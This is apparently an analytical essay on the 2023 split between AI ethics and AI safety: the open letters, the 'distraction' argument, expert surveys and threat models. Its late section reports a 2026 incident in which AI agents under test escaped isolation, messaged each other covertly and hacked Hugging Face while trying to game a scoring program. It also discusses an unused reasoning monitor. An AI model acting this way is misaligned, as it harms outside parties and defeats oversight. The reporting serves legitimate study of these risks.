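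Bender and Hanna then argue that companies and the academic groups they fund produce "junk science", which nobody can reproduce and which "AI doomers" cite to direct attention to a fantasy. Their examples are a 155-page Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and OpenAI's own technical report on the model. The pause letter cites both for its claim that AI was becoming human-competitive at general tasks. The criticism is partly fair, because OpenAI wouldn't describe GPT-4's training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model had solved new problems or remembered old ones. But this doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't solve new problems, and later models have solved many.

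Bender and Hanna urge readers to listen instead to scholars and activists who "practice peer review". This is what Gieryn calls boundary-work, and the safety side did it too. The Center for AI Safety told journalists that its signers included three Turing Award winners, the people who wrote the standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists. Each side claimed to speak for science and emphasized the feature of science in which it was stronger, which was famous people who had built the systems for the safety side and years of published studies of what such systems did to people for the ethics side.

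### The letter before Bletchley

On 30 October, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signers included the main American and European union federations, Amnesty International and Liberty, along with groups already close to AI ethics, such as the AI Now Institute. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the letter's main passages.

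They wrote about people who lose their jobs "by algorithm" or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. They complained that the summit was a closed event, too concerned with speculation about remote "existential risks" from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules." Above all, they wanted to be included. The TUC's Kate Bell said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. They didn't dismiss future dangers, but argued that dealing with today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is close to what Lazar and colleagues had written in May.

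The year's five collective texts differ most in whom they blame:

| Text | Harm | Cause | Who is at risk | Request | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, March | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | A race to build systems that nobody can predict or control | Society and humanity | A six-month pause, then audits, liability, watermarking and regulators | Laboratories in the race; "unelected tech leaders" |
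| Reply by the parrots authors, DAIR, March | Exploited workers, taken data, synthetic media, concentrated power | Companies' decisions, made for profit | Migrants, women, artists, content moderators, gig workers | Compulsory disclosure of data and model designs; accountable builders | AI companies and longtermists |
| Extinction-risk statement, Center for AI Safety, May | Extinction | "AI", with no further detail | Everyone | A priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war | None |
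| Conference statement, FAccT, June | Denied health care, manipulation, misinformation | Harmful AI systems at every level of capability | The public and its fundamental rights | Policy based on existing research and tools | None |
| Bletchley letter, Cantwell-Corn, October | Automated dismissal, unfair profiling, surveillance | Careless or oppressive uses of AI; a few powerful companies | Workers, communities, artists, small businesses | An equal seat at the table | Large technology companies, and the government that favoured them |

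The pause letter has more in common with the Bletchley letter than with the extinction-risk statement. Both letters object to a handful of companies making decisions for everyone else, and both ask governments to step in. Ethics researchers might have found it harder to describe the safety side as the industry's ally if the pause letter had remained that side's best-known document. The extinction-risk statement, released in May, made that description easy because the heads of the industry had signed it.

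### Was it a schism?

Journalists increasingly described the dispute as a schism. In July Bender wrote a post objecting to the word. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reprints the post's opening. She argues that a schism is a break in something that was once whole, so people who use the word imply that "AI safety" and "AI ethics" used to be one thing, which she calls "ahistorical".

She is right about the origins, since the two communities grew up separately. Even careful writers often make the mistake of describing a split. Roytburg and Miller refer to "this schism" a few sentences after saying the two communities "evolved in relative isolation", but groups that developed in isolation can't have split from each other.

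But the isolation was only relative. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* had listed fairness among the related problems in safety. That year Cambridge also opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which, according to Price and Connelly, aimed from the start to cover both near and distant risks. One paper in the pause letter's first footnote, about current AI as a contributor to existential risk, came from the 2022 meeting of AIES, an ethics conference. At FAccT's meeting in June 2023, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) examined systems that act with less and less human direction, a central worry in AI safety.

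The signatures are the best evidence of overlap. Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, signed both the pause letter and the statement from FAccT. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's existential-risk centre, and at least three other researchers. David Krueger, who had told Transformer how fringe existential risk once seemed to academics, signed the FAccT statement alongside Gebru, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed that statement and the one on extinction. Coser's theory predicts that a conflict will put pressure on people who belong to both groups, but in June 2023 at least some of them could still sign both sides' statements. It is easier, though, to find safety researchers on the FAccT list than prominent ethics researchers on the extinction list. That may reflect the wording as much as anyone's goodwill, because a person who fears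 extinction can accept all of the FAccT statement, while a person who thinks extinction is a fantasy can't accept the extinction statement.

None of this refutes Bender, since people can attend the same conference without belonging to the same movement. It is a bigger problem for the division she describes instead of a schism, with people making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" on one side and those who address "actual harms" on the other. Alan Chan fits neither group. He was the first author of the FAccT paper, signed the FAccT statement, and in August co-wrote an article for *Time* arguing that people should discuss both doomsday risks and present harms (Brauner and Chan, 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*).

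### What was firmer by December

The ethics side's account of itself had spread furthest. Gebru had attacked effective altruism before 2023, but in March it was still mainly a small circle of researchers who contrasted real present harms with imaginary future ones. By the end of October, *Nature* and more than 100 organisations, several of which represent millions of workers, had used some version of this contrast. They may not have learned it from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors. Unions had their own reasons to care about software that hires and fires people, and few of them were invited to a summit on "frontier" systems, which gave them another reason to draw the contrast. Many of these groups wouldn't call themselves part of AI ethics, but they shared the researchers' belief that those who suffer from AI now should have more say over it than those who sell it.

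People on the safety side could now be more open about their belief. Hendrycks was describing his own project when he called it a "coming-out", so the word deserves some suspicion, but the names are public, and a list headed by Hinton and Bengio is hard to call fringe. The community's relation to the AI companies had become less clear. Its best-known letter accused them of an out-of-control race in March, but their chief executives signed its best-known statement in May. The statement was much more useful than the letter to critics who said that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Bender was still making that argument in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her telling the BBC that the companies talk about a threat to humanity to distract people from "the environmental destruction and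 the labour exploitation".

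## Does talk of extinction take attention away from present harms?

The letters of 2023 brought wide attention to the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on extinction from AI takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. That June, Whittaker complained that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. In October, Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Many on the safety side answered that people can worry about both at once. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), for instance, argues for caring about both kinds of risk. Both sides were guessing about how attention works, and at first hardly anyone tested these guesses.

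People outside AI ethics use the argument too. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find it in an interview with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, and in remarks by Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, a company that ethics researchers want regulated.

### Who is supposed to be distracted?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as premises. Talk of extinction is said to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, let companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from real harms.

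The claim about investment comes partly from Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which says that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete for it and so encourages investment. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it probably caused much of the fear too. Even if the fear had attracted the money, some of it could have paid for work on present harms. Their objection is sound, though one of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

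Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that talk of extinction diverts the attention of regulators, the public and other AI researchers. It reasons that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Most versions of the argument explain less about how the diversion happens. But even if attention is finite, talk of extinction may not displace talk of present harms. A newspaper that runs a story on superintelligence might drop one on biased hiring software, or it might drop one on football instead.

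The argument is easier to test as separate claims about public worry, news coverage, research money and lawmakers' time. But nearly everything to do with AI got more attention after ChatGPT, so a rise in attention to present harms on any of these measures doesn't refute the argument. Without the talk of extinction, it might have risen further.

### Public worry

An experiment avoids that difficulty. Researchers can show stories about extinction to people chosen at random. If those people then care less about bias or job losses than people who didn't see the stories, the stories have distracted them.

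Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this three times in 2024 and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

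Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, and each of these groups read about a different topic: AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in writing quality.

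Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question could mix up an outcome's probability with its importance, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions.

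The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
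|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will fall below 0.05 by chance. Only the first row has an adjusted value below 0.05, and it counts against the distraction argument, since people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well.

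The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It did not recur in the third study. Calculating back from that study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 gives a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a true fall of 0.42 unlikely. However, the third study was not an exact repeat, because each person rated all the statements, whereas in the second each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

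The impact ratings are also odd because people rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, roughly the same as that of immediate harms and of benefits. Either they think a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software, or they understood "how significant" differently from the researchers. I would put more weight on the likelihood and capability ratings, where immediate harms came out clearly ahead.

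Participants also didn't have to choose between the risks. They could rate both extinction and bias eight out of ten, whereas someone who spends an evening campaigning against one can't spend it campaigning against the other. Reading five headlines once adds little to the year of similar headlines participants had already seen, and Prolific's users don't represent the population of either country. The experiments are evidence against a quick effect on what people say worries them, but they can't rule out a slow effect on what people do.

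A much smaller survey, of 82 people, supports the same conclusion. Respondents who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it somewhat more.

Talk of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on it have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners who want public support have a practical reason to talk about the ethics community's subjects.

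Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from the Zurich result than it supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### News coverage

The best evidence on news coverage would be a count of stories over several years, showing whether coverage of present harms fell, or grew more slowly than other AI coverage, when extinction was in the headlines. A comparison at a single time is less useful but easier to find. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the risks in news articles with those in academic papers, and finds that journalists give more prominence to tangible harms to society than academics do. Misinformation,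 for example, ranks seventh among the risks in the papers but is more prominent in the news. This makes it hard to argue that the press neglects present harms, though it can't show how much more coverage they would have had if extinction had not been discussed.

Google searches give a rough picture of how attention changed over time. After the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023, people searched for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more than before. They searched for most of the prominent ethics researchers and organisations about as much as before, or more. In a simple statistical model that adjusts for general interest in AI, interest in extinction risk was associated with slightly fewer searches for "copyright" and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation. Most of the other associations were close to zero. But the model assumes that nothing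 else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and people search for "copyright" for many reasons besides AI.

Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster during or after that spring. The quarrel may have made these critics better known, but the increase doesn't show that their new followers learned anything about data labellers.

By September 2026 the complaint had become more specific. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists covered his warning at length but hardly asked what it was based on. It cites Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed", with people from the industry treated as experts and its critics appearing, if at all, as sceptics. Detecting this would require counting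 whom journalists quote and on what subject, because a count of stories about bias would miss it.

Marcus (2026) makes a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks that Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the companies believe, but that some of what Coxon said was speculation or outside his expertise. Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023, but now says constant attention to end-of-the-world "fantasies" has made things worse.

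### Research money

The experiments provide little evidence about funders or legislators. Foundations have limited budgets and parliaments have limited time, so choosing one item often does mean leaving out another. A few dozen officials could also change their priorities after meeting an executive, even if the average voter's opinion did not change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

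To show that concern about extinction took money from work on present harms, one would need to find a funder who would have paid for that work but paid for work on extinction risk instead. The early figures don't fit that pattern. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but didn't say over how long they would give it.

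These grants came only a few months after the letters, and foundations can take that long to decide on a grant. They rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

Extinction work also received a lot of money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, reported in 2024. That is about three times what the ten foundations had promised, and anyone running a small ethics organisation could reasonably resent it. But the gift is evidence of displacement only if the donor would otherwise have paid for work such as audits of facial recognition, which seems unlikely for someone whose main fear is extinction. Displacement is more plausible where both kinds of work share a budget, as when a university department chooses its next professor or a company has a single team for responsible AI. A study of how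 those departments and companies choose between the two would be better evidence than funding totals.

### Lawmakers' time

The Bletchley summit is the strongest evidence that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that they didn't mean to minimise bias or job losses, and that existing international processes and national governments could handle those better. That is a sensible reason for an international meeting to choose global dangers, but the unions and campaigners who complained about the summit that week were right that the choice left less room on the agenda for other subjects.

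By contrast, President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes, although introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time. Better evidence that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms would be a bill on those harms that lost its hearing, its sponsor or its votes to a bill about catastrophe.

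Alarm about extinction may even have helped other causes. After the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own open letter. They were sceptical of the pause letter's more extreme warnings but used the moment to press for rules, and may have sped up the EU's AI Act. Similarly, The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* finds the new wave of alarm in September 2026 "frustrating" but counts it as good news that more lawmakers are talking seriously about regulation and that states and cities are acting.

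Later studies of what lawmakers discuss don't show extinction displacing all other concerns. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Job losses and insecure incomes make up 53.1 per cent of what the speakers said about threats, and control over people at work another 19.5 per cent. The study covers only speeches about work, so it can't show whether attention to other subjects, such as extinction, reduced the number of these speeches.

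Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from AI committees in 18 American states, which often inform new laws. The reports consistently give more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they tend to discuss superficially. They also give less space to unlikely, extreme scenarios than the research literature does. If something is taking these committees' attention away from present harms, it is more likely to be the promise of economic growth than the fear of extinction.

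Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The Bletchley summit fits that description but the executive order doesn't, so the answer seems to depend on who sets the agenda and how many issues it has room for.

### Rivals by assumption

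Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" presupposes a judgement about how likely extinction is. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a few decades, working to prevent that would be worthwhile even if it slowed down work on unfair credit scores. If the chance is close to zero, the work is a waste of time even if it takes nothing from anyone. The distraction argument therefore can't persuade people who fear extinction until someone shows them that the fear is unfounded.

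The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms works much better as a way for ethics researchers to define themselves than as a factual claim. They use it to present themselves as the people who deal with real harms, and they count every headline about superintelligence as a loss before anyone has measured whether it is one. Yudkowsky did the same from the safety side when he suspected bias researchers of broadening the word "safety" to kill efforts against extinction. The safety side more usually replies that the two concerns help each other. That is also an assumption, and an easy one for them to make when their own subject had three of the four roundtables.

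The Zurich experiments do little to weaken one version of the argument, that talk of machine minds moves responsibility from companies to their products. The Stochastic Parrots authors made this complaint in their reply to the pause letter, and in May 2023 Gebru told Fortune that this was "extremely distracting". The Contrarian repeated the point three years later, writing that discussion of what AI might decide to do reduces discussion of what its makers are choosing to do with it now. On this view people could worry about bias as much as ever and still forget whom to hold responsible. An experiment could test that by asking readers of extinction stories whom they blame and whether they want companies to be liable. The result isn't obvious, because many extinction warnings, including Coxon's and the pause letter, accuse the makers directly.

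The alarm of September 2026 revived the argument. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) combined it with the charge that the warnings are marketing. After WIRED interviewed Gebru that month, the researcher Alex Turner and Kelsey Piper, both on the safety side, replied that the list of "real" harms had shifted to autonomous weapons and swarms of AI agents.

Their reply is only partly fair about weapons. Whittaker was organising against military AI at Google years before the letters, so the subject was not new to critics of the industry. The reply is stronger about agents. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Such a break-in was hypothetical in 2021 and a present harm by the autumn of 2026. If critics accept a danger as real only once it has happened, they will respond too late to each new one. Still,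 a break-in at a company is far less serious than extinction, and a person can take such break-ins seriously without believing in the risk of extinction.

Gebru's older concerns also persist. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, the neglected problems are algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies, much the same as in 2021. These problems now compete for attention with national security and rivalry between states, as well as with hypothetical machines. Security has displaced them in at least one documented case, the exclusion of bias from the work of Britain's renamed AI Security Institute.

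## Where do their priorities and threat models really differ?

People who argue about whether extinction is a distraction usually already disagree about several other things. Each side has its own threat model, an account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, how it would happen, and who would be hurt. These accounts rest on at least five separate premises, and a person can agree with the safety community on some and the ethics community on others. Evidence could in principle settle some of these disagreements, but not those about what matters most.

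### Five premises

The most familiar disagreement is over whether to reason from AI systems as they are or as they may become. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) borrows a distinction from Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt's "engineering" approach starts from problems that existing systems already have, or have in a mild form that will probably get worse. His "philosophy" approach starts from a very advanced system and allows thought experiments about behavior that no current system is capable of. Most ethics researchers take the engineering approach, but so do many safety researchers. Bostrom is the clearest example of the philosophy approach. How fast AI will improve and how long the preparations will take are both questions of fact, but people discuss the second much less. If making a superhuman system safe takes ten years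 of research, and the research starts only when such a system exists, it will finish ten years too late.

Safety researchers mostly look for the cause of harm in the system's own behaviour, while ethics researchers look for it in the institutions that build and use it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that this difference comes partly from technical background. Arguments about extinction developed around reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and learns from rewards, so the machine in those arguments is an agent with a goal. Ethics researchers have studied a wider range of software, including programs that do nothing until a bank or a police force uses them.

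One can test this dispute case by case by asking whether the harm would still have happened if a better-run company had used the same system, or if the same company had used a less capable one. Often either change would have prevented it. In those cases, both the way the company was run and the system's capability were causes, and which one a person calls *the* cause depends on what they think people can change and who they think should be held responsible.

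The two sides also appear to differ in how they weigh a small chance of losing everything against certain harm to some people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects well-known researchers' guesses at p(doom), the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They range from zero (Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks) through about 50 per cent (Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky). When estimates are this far apart, the moral question of how to weigh the two harms hardly comes up. It matters mainly for people whose estimates fall in between, such as one in a thousand, where a sensible person could go either way.

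None of these numbers comes from an agreed method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each one as an individual's judgement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will cope. Ethics researchers tend to ask instead for a record of harm, such as an error rate or a wrongful arrest. A record of past harm can't include the first accident of a new kind, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the answer. People can check more modest forecasts, such as whether AI agents will break out of a test by a certain year, but they still have to decide how much evidence to demand before acting. That depends on whether they think it's worse to ignore a true warning or to act on a false one.

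Some people in both communities would rather not build AI at all, although the stereotype is that safety researchers want technical fixes and ethics researchers want laws. Yudkowsky, on the safety side, thinks AI will become too capable, whereas Bender, on the ethics side, thinks it doesn't work.

The choice between remedies depends largely on trust. A technical fix helps only if the company uses it even when doing so costs money. A law helps only if a regulator can tell whether the company has obeyed it, which often requires a technical test. Whether a remedy works is a question of fact, but whether a company should be free to choose its own is at least partly a question of values.

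### What experts say they believe

Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how common these views are. One of the largest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Only 3 per cent named existential risk.

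O'Donovan and colleagues present that 3 per cent as a corrective to the safety community's interest in speculative, long-term risks. That is partly fair, but another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and only 4.5 per cent named bias, the subject that made AI ethics famous. If a low figure shows that a community has the wrong priorities, the survey counts against both communities.

Asking researchers for a single worry also leaves out how likely they think a catastrophe is. An earlier survey, in 2023, asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities instead. By Field's account, roughly 40 per cent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above one in ten. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think catastrophe fairly likely and still name misinformation, which she sees every day. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they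 could see the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Those are fair points, though the London team also had a view about what AI safety neglects. The disagreement over evidence includes which questions surveys should ask.

The London survey has several limitations. Its response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3 per cent of the people invited finished it. It was in English, and 81 per cent of the respondents were men. It also took place two years before the events of July 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

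According to Tech Brew (2025), survey respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI quickly and to see more benefit than risk. Expecting very powerful machines therefore does not make someone a safety advocate unless they also expect those machines to be hard to control.

To find out why experts disagree, Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, and their opinions tended to fall into two groups. In the first, AI is a controllable tool: future systems won't have goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent: advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about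 catastrophe.

The respondents don't divide as neatly as these patterns of opinion suggest. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is a reasonable position.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation may run the other way, since people who worry about AI read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, including a warning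 by Stuart Russell and a news story that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. That would be surprising if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, although people can't learn much from a few minutes' reading.

The sample is too small to say much about safety researchers. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. A worse gap for this dispute is that Field had no group of ethics researchers and asked nobody how much they knew about fairness or labour. People in the "tool" cluster tended to want general AI sooner and to worry less about it. Bender also thinks AI is a tool without goals, but she wants less of it. Field describes an argument between safety researchers and the industry's optimists, and the ethics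 community fits neither side. One respondent came close to its position, writing that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### One break-in, two explanations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave the models exercises to do as agents, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the exercises were impossible. Agents found ways to leave messages for each other and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

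OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked so that they could trick it, but the attack didn't improve their scores. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were worried about a check that its version of the test didn't include.

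Safety researchers have been predicting something like this since they described a hypothetical cleaning robot that stops looking for mess. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded them for probing the systems around them, and that they rarely gave up on exercises they couldn't do. Some described the attack in their written reasoning as outside their task but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. That fits the old argument that a machine can be dangerous without malice. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

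Someone who focuses on institutions will notice other parts of the same story. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. It now estimates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although the estimate is for the current version, which may be better than July's. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold.

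A person who asked only the institutional questions would conclude that OpenAI had been careless, which OpenAI largely concedes in its own report, but might not ask why the carelessness had such a strange result. Most badly supervised software doesn't attack another company. A competitor with better managers might have caught the agents sooner, but its model would still have behaved this way when it got the chance.

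Someone who asked only the safety questions would learn a lot about the agents but could easily overlook who decided to leave the monitor off, what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, and whether anyone outside OpenAI could have ordered it to stop.

The outside investigation had a similar gap. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary under the same title that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a study of 7 to 13 July only. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that METR saw almost nothing from before 7 July. Both periods exclude the ignored warnings of late May.

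METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says it stands by its findings. In an unusually candid footnote, it also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. Ethics researchers have this kind of pressure in mind when they object to letting companies choose who examines them.

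The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents and outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with broad access to models and training data. An ethics researcher could have made most of these proposals. OpenAI's remedies sound sensible but leave the decisions with OpenAI: better isolation, more monitoring, training that teaches models to stop when a task is impossible, and clearer rules about who may halt a test.

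The incident also bears on a statement that 35 per cent of Field's respondents agreed with, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". That ability is of little help to people who don't know their AIs are behaving badly. OpenAI could turn its agents off, and began stopping the tests on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by then, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until the next day.

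### One frame for both threat models

Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two threat models together by distinguishing two ways AI could end civilisation. A *decisive* catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence like the paperclip machine. An *accumulative* catastrophe happens when many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses permanently under a shock it might once have survived. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

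Her example is set in 2040. Faked media have left people unsure what to believe, criminals can break into private and public networks through household gadgets, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven attack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't trust each other or their governments enough to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

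The main attraction of this story is that it involves no superintelligence, so a person who thinks that language models are stochastic parrots can believe every step of it. Kasirzadeh also argues that decisive risks call for central control, on the model of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for trouble that could spread from bank to bank. After the Hugging Face break-in, the central authority would ask whether anyone should be training such a model, and the sector bodies would ask how often such incidents happen. METR has begun to answer the second question by documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

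Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to Covid-19. The pandemic showed how quickly a shock can spread, but not that recovery is impossible, and most economies did recover. The final attack in her example is also so large that it's hard to tell how much the earlier decay contributed. She accepts that nobody yet knows how to identify the thresholds or estimate the probabilities, and proposes computer simulations. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, which may be right but doesn't establish how likely either is.

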